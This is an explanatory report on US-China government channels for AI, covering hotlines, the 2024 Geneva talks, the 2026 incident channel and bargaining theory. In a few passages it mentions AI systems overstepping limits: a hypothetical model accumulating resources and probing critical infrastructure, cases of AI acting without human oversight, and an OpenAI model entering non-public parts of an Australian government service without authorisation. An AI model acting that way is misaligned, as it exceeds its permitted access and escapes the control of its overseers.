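# Diplomatic channels on AI: whether agreeing who talks to whom is an outcome, and what such channels do

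## What is a diplomatic channel, and what is a diplomatic outcome?

The United States and China ended a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026 by announcing a government dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) and a separate communication channel for AI incidents. Neither government promised to build, test or use AI differently.

A diplomatic channel is an agreed, repeatable way for two or more governments to reach each other on a subject. Much of what governments tell each other already goes through embassies and foreign ministries. Governments add a dedicated channel when this route is too slow, or when the subject is so technical that diplomats would only be relaying messages between specialists. Some channels are equipment that goes unused for years, others are committees, and a few are little more than a list of telephone numbers.

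### Kinds of channel

A hotline is a channel that governments keep open for urgent messages between leaders, ministers or militaries. The best-known leaders' hotline is the Direct Communications Link, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1963 after ordinary messages proved too slow in the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and added a Direct Telephone Link between their militaries in 2008, according to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024).

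A notification centre mostly handles routine messages, which governments have agreed to send when a specified event occurs or is planned. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that send each other standard messages, such as notices of missile launches. Such a centre has little to do until an agreement specifies which events require a message. A treaty commission also depends on an earlier agreement. The two countries created the Standing Consultative Commission under their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and their delegates met there in private to raise complaints about compliance.

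A dialogue is a series of official meetings to exchange views, which may or may not be required to produce anything. American and Chinese officials met for one on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A working group is a standing body of officials from several governments that meets to do defined work, though governments use both terms loosely. A contact directory requires the least of its members. Each government lists an office, called its point of contact, where the others can send messages or requests. United Nations members have had one for cyber incidents since 2024.

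A hotline can still work after a decade without use if somebody tests it, but a dialogue ends when the governments stop meeting, even if they still call it a dialogue.

Everything described so far is official, which diplomats call Track 1. The participants speak for their governments and can commit them, within their instructions. In Track 2 talks, scientists, scholars and retired officials speak for themselves. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among leading AI scientists, are Track 2. In 2024 the participants issued a statement in Beijing warning that unsafe AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity. They could sign it fairly easily because it did not bind any ministry. But because they cannot commit their governments, a government cannot use them to reach another government in an emergency. Participants in Track 2 meetings can be the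 first to discuss an idea for a channel, but the meetings are not themselves channels between governments.

### What two governments have to settle

A working channel requires at least six decisions: who speaks for each side, on what subjects, with what authority, by what means, how often, and what each side must do when a message arrives.

Choosing who speaks is often the hardest of the six. Each government has to name a counterpart, the official or office that deals with the other side on the subject. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) called this a modest deliverable. (A deliverable is a result that governments prepare to announce at a summit.) Matt Sheehan, who wrote the part on AI, pointed out that the Chinese leadership had given mixed signals about which body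 would lead. The Cyberspace Administration of China had written the country's AI regulations, while the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit. The two bodies had different capabilities and concerns, so a question about model testing could have been handled quite differently depending on which one received it.

The subjects a channel covers affect who should staff it. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, but governments have not agreed on a definition. Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, imagines two cases. In one, an American autonomous weapon loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants Beijing to know that whatever the weapon is doing is unintended. In the other, China learns that a civilian laboratory in a third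 country has trained a system that is now accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. A colonel could handle the first call, but the second needs someone who understands commercial AI models and can reach the people running them. A single channel for "AI incidents" would have to serve both cases, or the governments would have to specify which one they meant.

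Authority determines whether the person who receives a message can answer it or only log it. The means include the equipment, the language, the choice between voice and text, and whether the desk is staffed overnight. Frequency refers to the meeting schedule for a dialogue and the testing schedule for a hotline. The duty on receiving a message can be limited. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to deliver the other's messages promptly to its own head of government, but neither promised to reply.

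An announcement can settle one of these points and leave the others open. China's official summary of the September 2026 summit, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), gave a broad subject for the new AI dialogue, "risks and benefits", and a month for its next meeting, but only a subject for the incident channel. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the incident channel's purpose more fully, as a direct way to raise the alarm about serious incidents, in remarks that appear in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify staffing, a threshold for reporting an incident or what happens after an alert.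 The governments may have settled some of this in private, since they are not obliged to publish such details.

A channel can also have established procedures and still go unanswered. At their 2023 summit, Biden and Xi also revived several military contacts that China had suspended the year before, including telephone links between operational commanders. The procedures were old and the counterparts familiar, but Isaac Kardon, writing with Huang and colleagues, doubted whether the Chinese military would pick up the telephone in a crisis, which no procedure could ensure.

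### Output, behaviour and effect

Xinhua, China's state news agency, also published the results of the 2026 summit under a second headline, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The eight include a tariff arrangement covering $30 billion, the AI dialogue with its incident channel, a shared recollection that the two countries were allies in the Second World War, and two giant pandas for the zoo in Atlanta. If an outcome is anything two governments agree to announce, the AI channel qualifies, but that definition is broad enough to include the pandas as well.

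Other observers used the word more strictly. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, wrote as the summit closed that it had produced no formal AI agreement, only plans for an incident line. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs, but quoted the Beijing analyst Wang Zichen, who saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". These observers disagree about what sort of result matters, not about what the two governments announced. Using three words instead of one makes the disagreement easier to follow.

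An output is a thing that now exists: a signed text, a telephone line, a committee with a date for its next meeting. A change in behaviour means that officials do something they would otherwise not have done, such as sending a warning or delaying an exercise until the other side knows about it. An effect is a difference in the world that follows from the behaviour, such as a crisis avoided or a risk reduced. (Scholars of international environmental agreements draw much the same distinction under the names output, outcome and impact, which is a trap for the unwary, because their "outcome" means only the change in behaviour.)

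The US-China Direct Telephone Link illustrates all three. The output dates from 2008. The behaviour came in 2020, when, by Ruhl's account, American defence officials learned that the Chinese military sincerely feared a surprise attack, and American officers reportedly used the link to reassure Beijing. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, allegedly told his counterpart that he would call ahead of any attack. The effect would be Chinese commanders refraining from something dangerous as a result, but we can't tell whether they did, because governments classify most crisis communications and nobody can rerun 2020 without the link. Ruhl thinks that hotlines do appear to have calmed some crises, but grants that their effectiveness is hard to assess.

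Behaviour is easier to observe than an effect, but a call log does not fully show whether a channel changed behaviour. If the same general would otherwise have sent the same message through an embassy, the line changed little beyond the route and perhaps the speed. A log can also miss changes in behaviour. A ministry that expects questions from a foreign counterpart may start collecting information it had never collected before, even if nobody ever calls.

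Any claim about a channel's effects also has to name the risk it affects. Kardon thought renewed calls between the American and Chinese militaries might well make unintended escalation less likely, but could not prevent intended escalation. With AI, it is also hard to know where to look for effects. In 2023, Sheehan advised Washington to put mutual awareness and the exchange of best practices ahead of binding agreements, because he expected each country's own regulations to do more for safety than any treaty between them. If he was right, a successful dialogue might lead, years later, to a clause in a Chinese technical standard that contains nothing linking it to the dialogue.

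### Obligation, precision and delegation

Outputs differ in how firmly they bind a government. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a widely used article in international relations, divides that firmness into three dimensions, each a matter of degree.

Obligation means that a rule or commitment legally binds a state, so that other states can judge its conduct under international law and an injured state can bring a claim. Obligation is weakest in texts whose signatories expressly deny any intention to be legally bound, such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the East-West accord on security and cooperation in Europe. Precision means that a rule defines unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that states have given third parties authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. It ranges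 from ordinary diplomacy at the low end to an international court at the high end. Law is "hard" when all three are high, or at least when obligation and delegation are, and "soft" in the many weaker combinations.

Precision matters more between countries than within them, because international courts and agencies are few and governments rarely use them. A judge can work out what "reckless" driving means in domestic law, but Abbott and colleagues observe that states usually interpret vague international rules for themselves. If a government promises to report "serious" AI incidents and the term is left undefined, that government decides whether its own incident was serious. But a more precise rule is not always more constraining. Drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign reading "drive slowly" but not for a 55 limit. Similarly, a list of five reportable kinds of AI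 incident would give a government a respectable reason not to report a sixth kind.

A bare channel, a duty to notify and a limit on arms can all be rated on these scales. In the table below, the ratings for arms treaties come from Abbott and colleagues, and the other two rows apply their definitions. The notification duty comes from the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union bound themselves to warn each other before any planned launch of a missile that would leave the launching country's territory in the other's direction.

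| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | What each government has promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare channel (the US-China AI incident channel, on its public terms of September 2026) | Low | Low | Low | To set up a way of communicating |
| Notification duty (missile launches, 1971) | High | High | Low | To tell the other side about certain events |
| Arms limit (US-Soviet arms control treaties) | High | High | Low | To restrict its own weapons |

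The bare channel rates low on all three scales, and Abbott and colleagues give the Group of 7, the club of large industrial democracies, low ratings on all three as well. The duty to notify and the arms limit get identical scores, although the first requires a government only to send a message and the second may require it to give up missiles. This is because the scales measure how firmly a government has bound itself, not how much it has given up. Abbott and colleagues say explicitly that legal form and substantive content are separate matters. A promise merely to communicate can therefore be hard law, while an agreement can be soft even if it is substantive, meaning that it commits a government to do, stop or limit something beyond communicating.

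The paper cites an argument by two of its authors, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, that softer arrangements may best accommodate states whose interests diverge, and it does not assume that harder arrangements are better. Soft commitments are easier to reach and restrict governments less. They also leave room to adjust when nobody is sure what the problem will look like in five years, as is the case with AI. However, a state cannot bring a legal claim when the other side breaks a non-binding promise, and has to rely on political pressure instead.

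Abbott and colleagues thought research was still needed on whether the difference between binding and non-binding texts changes much in practice, at least where no court has authority over the text. They took states' careful wording as a sign that states believe it does. They deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that others could test the point, so a low score in the table does not predict whether anyone will use the channel. Scores can also change. Governments began the ozone regime in 1985 with a binding convention written mostly in general language, and two years later they added the much more precise Montreal Protocol. The international whaling regime, by contrast, stayed at roughly the same level of legalisation even as the substance of its rules changed.

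## What channels on AI have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have twice agreed to hold government talks on AI. The first agreement, in November 2023, led to a single meeting. The two governments worked out the second from May to September 2026, and it added the incident channel.

### One day in Geneva

Biden and Xi made the first agreement on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California, during that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In its readout (its published account of the meeting), the White House promised talks about the risks of advanced AI systems. Beijing listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. Neither government gave a date or said who would take part.

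The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after six months of arranging the meeting. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Sheehan had pointed to the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology as the bodies with a claim to lead, but Beijing put a diplomat in charge and included officials from both bodies in the delegation.

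American officials had told reporters beforehand that they expected no deliverables and that US technology policy was not up for negotiation. The two governments' separate readouts were consistent with this. Both called the talks constructive. The White House reported an exchange of views on AI safety and risk management, complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and said the two countries should keep lines of communication open. Beijing said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI and protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Each side therefore spent part of the day on a complaint the other had already ruled out discussing seriously.

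No second round of talks followed, although officials were still discussing one when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024. Neither government published a reason, but any of three factors might have been enough to prevent it. According to later press accounts, American participants were disappointed that China had sent diplomats rather than the technical specialists they had hoped for. Beijing still objected to chip controls. The American election was also approaching, and a Chinese ministry had little reason to build relationships with officials who might be gone by January.

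### The Lima statement

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi made the two governments' most substantive statement on AI in those years. They met in Lima on 16 November 2024, again alongside an APEC summit, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments' readouts included the nuclear statement in nearly the same words, which is much firmer evidence of an agreement than a claim by one side.

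The sentence restated existing US policy. In 2022, the Biden administration had committed to keeping a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and in early May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly urged China and Russia to make the same declaration. China had not previously said this jointly with the United States, so any concession was China's.

The Lima statement rules out weapon systems that could launch a nuclear strike without a human decision, so it goes beyond a promise to communicate. But it rates low on the scales of Abbott and colleagues, because it is a line in two press releases rather than a treaty, no outside body interprets it, and its wording on "control" is imprecise. An officer who has three minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation to launch might or might not count as being in control. There is also no sign that either military had been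 planning to automate the decision, so nobody can point to a change in behaviour. The Geneva delegations may have helped to make the statement possible, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

### A gap, and a second start in Beijing

After returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump escalated a trade war with China that, according to ABC News, had repercussions around the world. He and Xi agreed a truce when they met in South Korea that October, but official talks on AI did not resume. The two governments went two years and four months after the Geneva session without holding another.

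The restart came at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced that the two countries would launch a government dialogue on AI, but the United States issued no parallel statement. By July, the South China Morning Post was describing the result as an agreement to launch a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The summit also led to a Board of Trade, a body for negotiating reciprocal tariff cuts, whose later progress is a useful comparison for the AI talks.

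### Finding a counterpart

The United States put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge of the AI talks, then waited for China to name his counterpart. Liao Min, a vice minister of finance and a veteran of the trade negotiations, reportedly took part in the early contacts, but China is not known to have officially given him that role.

As a finance minister, Bessent was an odd choice to discuss AI escaping human control. The practical argument for him was that he and Vice Premier He Lifeng already led the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which had met seven times before the autumn of 2026. Adding AI to those consultations put it on the agenda of officials who were going to meet anyway, and meant that a much more senior Chinese official would handle it than in Geneva. It also meant that the officials had to divide their time between AI and trade issues such as soybeans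 and tariffs.

Beijing said little in public during this time. On 7 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry about reports that AI talks might take place within weeks. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, neither confirmed nor denied the talks. She replied that the two sides were keeping in touch on the matter, Xinhua reported in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* ("Foreign ministry: China and the US are in communication on AI") (邵 and 冯, 2026).

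Meanwhile, pressure for talks was growing in the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (International Business Times, 2026) attributed it to the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and to several cases of AI systems acting without human oversight. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all called for tighter regulation of the most advanced systems, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China. Neither government liked restrictions at first. Trump called fears that AI threatens human existence a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help America.

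The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington. Bessent said that the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*), which is about the clearest American acknowledgement that the May summit had started something on AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent proposed the alert system at this meeting, the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. The subject of chips had soured the Geneva talks. Bessent afterwards called the New York meeting "very successful" (CNA, 2026, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*).

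Within a day, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried a Xinhua report that the teams had discussed AI. On 24 September the commerce ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, gave the discussion a higher status, calling it the two sides' first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism. The Geneva talks had taken place under a different arrangement, and the ministry was counting afresh. The spokesman said that follow-up would go through the same mechanism but did not mention an alert system. On the same day, the foreign ministry declined to confirm that there would be a hotline.

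### Two accounts of one agreement

Confirmation came about a day and a half later. According to the Chinese readout reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump in their talks on 24 September that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and together prevent misuse of the technology. The White House published its results late on Friday 25 September, Washington time, in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing published its own on Saturday. The International Business Times article quoted the AI passages of both.

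| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| What the governments have done about it | "established" it | agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

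The passages are so similar that officials must have worked from a shared draft. That alone is progress since May, when only one side announced anything.

The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". He told the UN General Assembly that week that the US government would replace it with "super intelligence" in all its documents. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) quoted his claim that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on it. Beijing's text does not support that claim, since it uses "AI" throughout.

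In most contexts the two names are synonyms and the dispute over them is harmless. But outside the administration, "superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. An official who read "SI incidents" in that sense could conclude that an ordinary model breaking into a government server did not count as one. Nobody has publicly proposed this reading, but the governments have given their incident channel two names and published no definition of either.

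The White House said the next session would take place "by November", and Beijing said "in November". The two wordings differ less than they seem to, because a session in late November would fit Beijing's and, on a generous reading, the White House's. A session in October would fit only the White House's. Both governments called the session the "next" one, which implies that they counted the New York talks as the previous one.

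The White House announced the dialogue as already established, but the two governments only agreed to establish the incident channel. Xinhua's brief English announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), also used the wording "agree to establish". Bessent had proposed the channel only days earlier, so the delegations had little time to agree on anything beyond its creation.

A Chinese source close to the talks gave that explanation too. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), a commentary of 2 October from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted people involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very tight and that the two countries planned to move on to specifics in November. The commentary listed the remaining questions, which cover nearly everything an incident channel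 needs apart from the means of communication: what counts as a major risk, which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control, which incidents a government has to report and how quickly, what information it has to share, and what happens if it doesn't.

The same summit produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, which is a separate arrangement. Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry repeated on 28 September that it was willing to continue exchanges through the government dialogue on AI. The commerce ministry, however, had said that follow-up to the New York talks belonged to the trade consultations. The two positions could easily coexist, with the foreign ministry answering reporters and the commerce ministry running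 the meetings, but American officials could not have learned from these statements which ministry to contact about AI.

### What each side wanted from November

Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). One purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also mentioned the incident channel, which the governments had still only agreed to establish seven weeks after the summit.

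The American and Chinese lists overlap on incident alerts and only partly on the rest. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not mention testing before release or human authority over consequential decisions. The Chinese commentary called for placing AI governance in a wider framework, with full Chinese participation and a voice for more countries. That is close to what Beijing said in Geneva about the United Nations, and the Trump administration has firmly refused such a framework. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A bilateral channel may have appealed to him partly because it came without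 rules.

According to EconoTimes, Bessent also described the channel narrowly, as a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Washington could use it to warn Beijing about an American model, but it is not obvious that it could also ask about a Chinese one or raise an alarm about a laboratory in a third country, which was one of Ruhl's two cases. Xinhua's phrase, "AI-related incidents", is broader and could cover both.

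The two governments have not published enough to show which AI incidents one would have to notify the other about under the September agreement. In June 2026, for example, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health insurance statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether Washington would have to notify Beijing of such an incident, because the model was American and acted without authorisation, but the system was Australian and the known damage was small.

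### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November 2026, for about an hour, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The mood was warm, and Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. This time, the friction over chips did not stop the leaders from discussing AI.

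The day after the meeting, Bessent announced what sounded like a major agreement. In an interview with the television network CNBC, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described it three times, and the versions differ:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
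- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version is so broad that it would prohibit an AI system from firing automatically at incoming missiles, as guns on some warships already can. The other two would allow that system, because shooting down a missile is not a major operation. They would also allow a human to order an attack and let software choose the individual targets. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so the first version would tighten American practice considerably, while the other two might not change it.

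Beijing's readout doesn't confirm any of the three. Xinhua published it on the afternoon of the meeting in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; 杨 and 王, 2026). Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His remarks are compatible with Bessent's account, but they don't mention the military, and he had already said much the same about human control in September. The readout records no agreement between the two leaders on AI, although it does record one to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability.

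In one small concession to Trump, the Chinese text uses "super intelligence" (超级智能) in its summary of his remarks, listing it with agriculture and energy as areas for more cooperation. Its summary of Xi's remarks uses only "artificial intelligence" (人工智能). The drafters were apparently willing to report the American name as Trump's usage but not to adopt it.

After the Lima meeting in 2024, both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons, so each can cite the other's words. In 2026 Bessent, a member of the American cabinet, described a much wider commitment on television, but China's record leaves it out. He may have reported the conversation faithfully, since leaders do agree on things that their staff never write down. But if a Chinese officer later delegated an attack to software, the United States would have no Chinese text to cite. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen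 (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

### Did the November session take place?

There is no public sign that the session had taken place by 24 November. A week earlier, on the eve of the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for it. The Chinese readout of 19 November did not mention one. When Bessent listed the trip's achievements on 20 November, he spoke about military decisions. On 24 November, the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") still had a caption that listed the next dialogue as set for November. Neither government is known to have announced a session or a list of participants in the last six days of the month.

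The Board of Trade is a fair comparison because it came out of the same summits and involves many of the same officials. Its members first met by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced the meeting on 19 November along with plans for a working group on agriculture, according to Ng. So officials could organise a meeting that month when they wanted one. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to show results on something easy first.

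The same example is a reason not to read too much into the lack of an announcement. Six days passed between the Board of Trade's meeting and the announcement, and a similar delay would push news of a late November AI session into December. The governments could also count talks in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, if Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI on the sidelines of the leaders' meeting there. Bessent had said in advance that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, and he travelled to China for it. He Lifeng sat in on the Chinese side. Neither government has publicly said that the exchange took place there.

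The incident channel is in a similar position. By late November, no government had publicly named its staff, equipment or procedures. Officials may have exchanged telephone numbers in private, and such a channel could work to some extent. But on the public record, the incident channel's status has not changed since 26 September.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies. Reuters expected them to settle the final tariff cuts there, along with the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government has said publicly what it is preparing on AI.

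| Matter | What is settled | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue | Both governments announced it in September 2026 | Its name, and which Chinese ministry runs it |
| Counterparts | Bessent and He Lifeng led the September talks | Who deals with AI between their meetings |
| Agenda | Risks and benefits; both sides want to discuss incident alerts | Testing before release (Bessent's request); a wider role for other countries (a Chinese request) |
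| November session | Both governments promised one | Whether it took place, and who attended |
| Incident channel | Both governments agreed to establish one | Staff, equipment, reporting threshold, deadline and duty to respond |
| Nuclear weapons | Both governments affirmed human control in November 2024 | What "control" requires |
| Other military decisions | Xi and Bessent both favour human control in general terms | Whether China accepts Bessent's account, and which version of it |
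| Miami, December 2026 | Trump and Xi expect to meet | Whether they will take up AI |

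## Why would knowing whom to call change anything?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither had publicly said who would answer it. How much this matters depends on what an agreed contact adds to embassies, public statements and the phone numbers officials already have. Most of the relevant theory comes from economists and political scientists writing about war, who had more reservations about channels than governments usually express when announcing one.

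### Finding each other

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, an option that each person expects the other to expect.

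A focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. A couple who lose each other in a department store might both think of the lost-and-found desk, but that won't help if the store has several. Schelling also gave people a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones.

In September 2026, the Chinese government's public statements left unclear which ministry handled AI. An American official worried about a Chinese model could have contacted several offices at once, but each might have assumed that another would reply, or two might have sent different answers. None would have had a clear duty to respond. An agreed contact solves this problem even if it isn't the best office for the job.

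Schelling applied the idea to crises in an essay from the same year, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005 reprint). He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to make procedural, intellectual and physical preparations for accidents and false alarms. Procedurally, they would agree on "who gets in touch with whom". Intellectually, they would work out in advance what would reassure the other side and what to demand from it in return. Physically, they would keep inspectors and equipment within a few hours' travel of wherever they might have to check a claim. A telephone number covers only the procedural preparation, which is also the cheapest.

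Governments can coordinate somewhat without a channel. Schelling pointed out that American and Soviet bombers seemed to keep to certain lines on their patrols, although as far as he knew nobody had negotiated them. Both countries had also stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time without a formal agreement. But he thought unspoken limits had to be simple and obvious, such as no nuclear weapons at all, or nothing beyond a certain river. It is hard to see an equally obvious line between a serious AI incident and a minor one. If Schelling was right, governments will have to discuss AI incidents more explicitly than they did bomber patrols.

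The value of a quick contact also depends on how quickly governments have to act. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling argued that decisions, not accidents, cause wars. A government that loses nothing by waiting an hour can spend that hour looking for better evidence. He therefore put much of his hope in missiles and bombers that could survive a surprise attack, because their owners would not have to rush. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that breaks into a power company. If the company can disconnect the affected computers and run on backups, its government probably has time to send a note through an embassy. A note would be too slow if the damage were spreading every minute.

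Schelling also saw a use for a channel once the initial scare was over. Suppose an accident has put both militaries on high alert. Both now know it was an accident, but whichever stands down first will be exposed to attack. They need to agree on a schedule for standing down together. That takes several messages in both directions, and it is much easier if they have settled beforehand how to negotiate.

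All of this assumes that both governments want to be in touch, and sometimes one does not. In one of Schelling's games, two people had to meet, but only one knew where the other was. Most of those who didn't know stayed put, and nearly all of their partners walked the whole way. The people who stayed put benefited from being out of contact. A government that has just occupied a disputed reef might likewise prefer not to hear proposals for an hour or two.

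### Why talk can be worthless

It is not clear that a direct contact between Washington and Beijing would have helped in the Korean War. In October 1950, China warned through an Indian diplomat that it would intervene if American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. Washington did not ask Beijing whether to take such warnings seriously, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the results calamitous. But if Washington had asked, China would have had every reason to say yes, whether or not it intended to fight, because a threat that the Americans believed might have stopped them without China having to fight.

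The political scientist James Fearon turned this difficulty into a general theory in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He started from the premise that war is wasteful. Suppose two countries are arguing over $100. Each has a 50% chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would cost each of them $20. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, so they ought to be able to find one.

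The two sides may fail to agree if each knows something the other doesn't. If both are certain that they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. They could solve this by sharing what they know, but each also wants a good deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight. It may also have reasons to hide its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it said its army was better than it looked, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

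Fearon then added communication to his model. Before one country decides how much disputed territory to seize, the other can announce what it would fight for. If making the announcement does not itself leave that country worse off, the risk of war stays the same (apart from some cases in which the first country chooses at random how much to seize). This is because if an announcement led to a smaller seizure, every country would make it, including those that had no intention of fighting, so the listener would learn nothing from it.

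The crisis of July 1914 shows that having contacts is not enough, because Germany knew exactly whom to talk to in Russia and discounted what it heard. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador in person that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Two exceptions to Fearon's result matter for channels. A message can be credible if the government gives something up or takes a risk to send it, for example by mobilising troops or staking its reputation at home on it. A government can also build a reputation for honesty if similar situations come up often enough. This is a good reason to use a channel for small incidents as well as large ones, since a ministry that has told the truth about twenty minor failures has a record to point to. However, a ministry planning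 one big lie would have the same reason to tell the truth about minor ones.

### When interests partly overlap

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot check. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), Schelling had already noted that such messages work differently between partners and opponents, and interest in the intermediate cases led to the standard model, from Sobel and Crawford's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Most real messages between governments are intermediate cases, because governments rarely have identical or completely opposed interests.

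Crawford and Sobel modeled a sender who knows something a receiver needs to know, but who wants a somewhat different response than the receiver would choose. They showed that the sender will report only a range, not an exact value. The more the sender's and receiver's preferences diverge, the less the receiver can learn.

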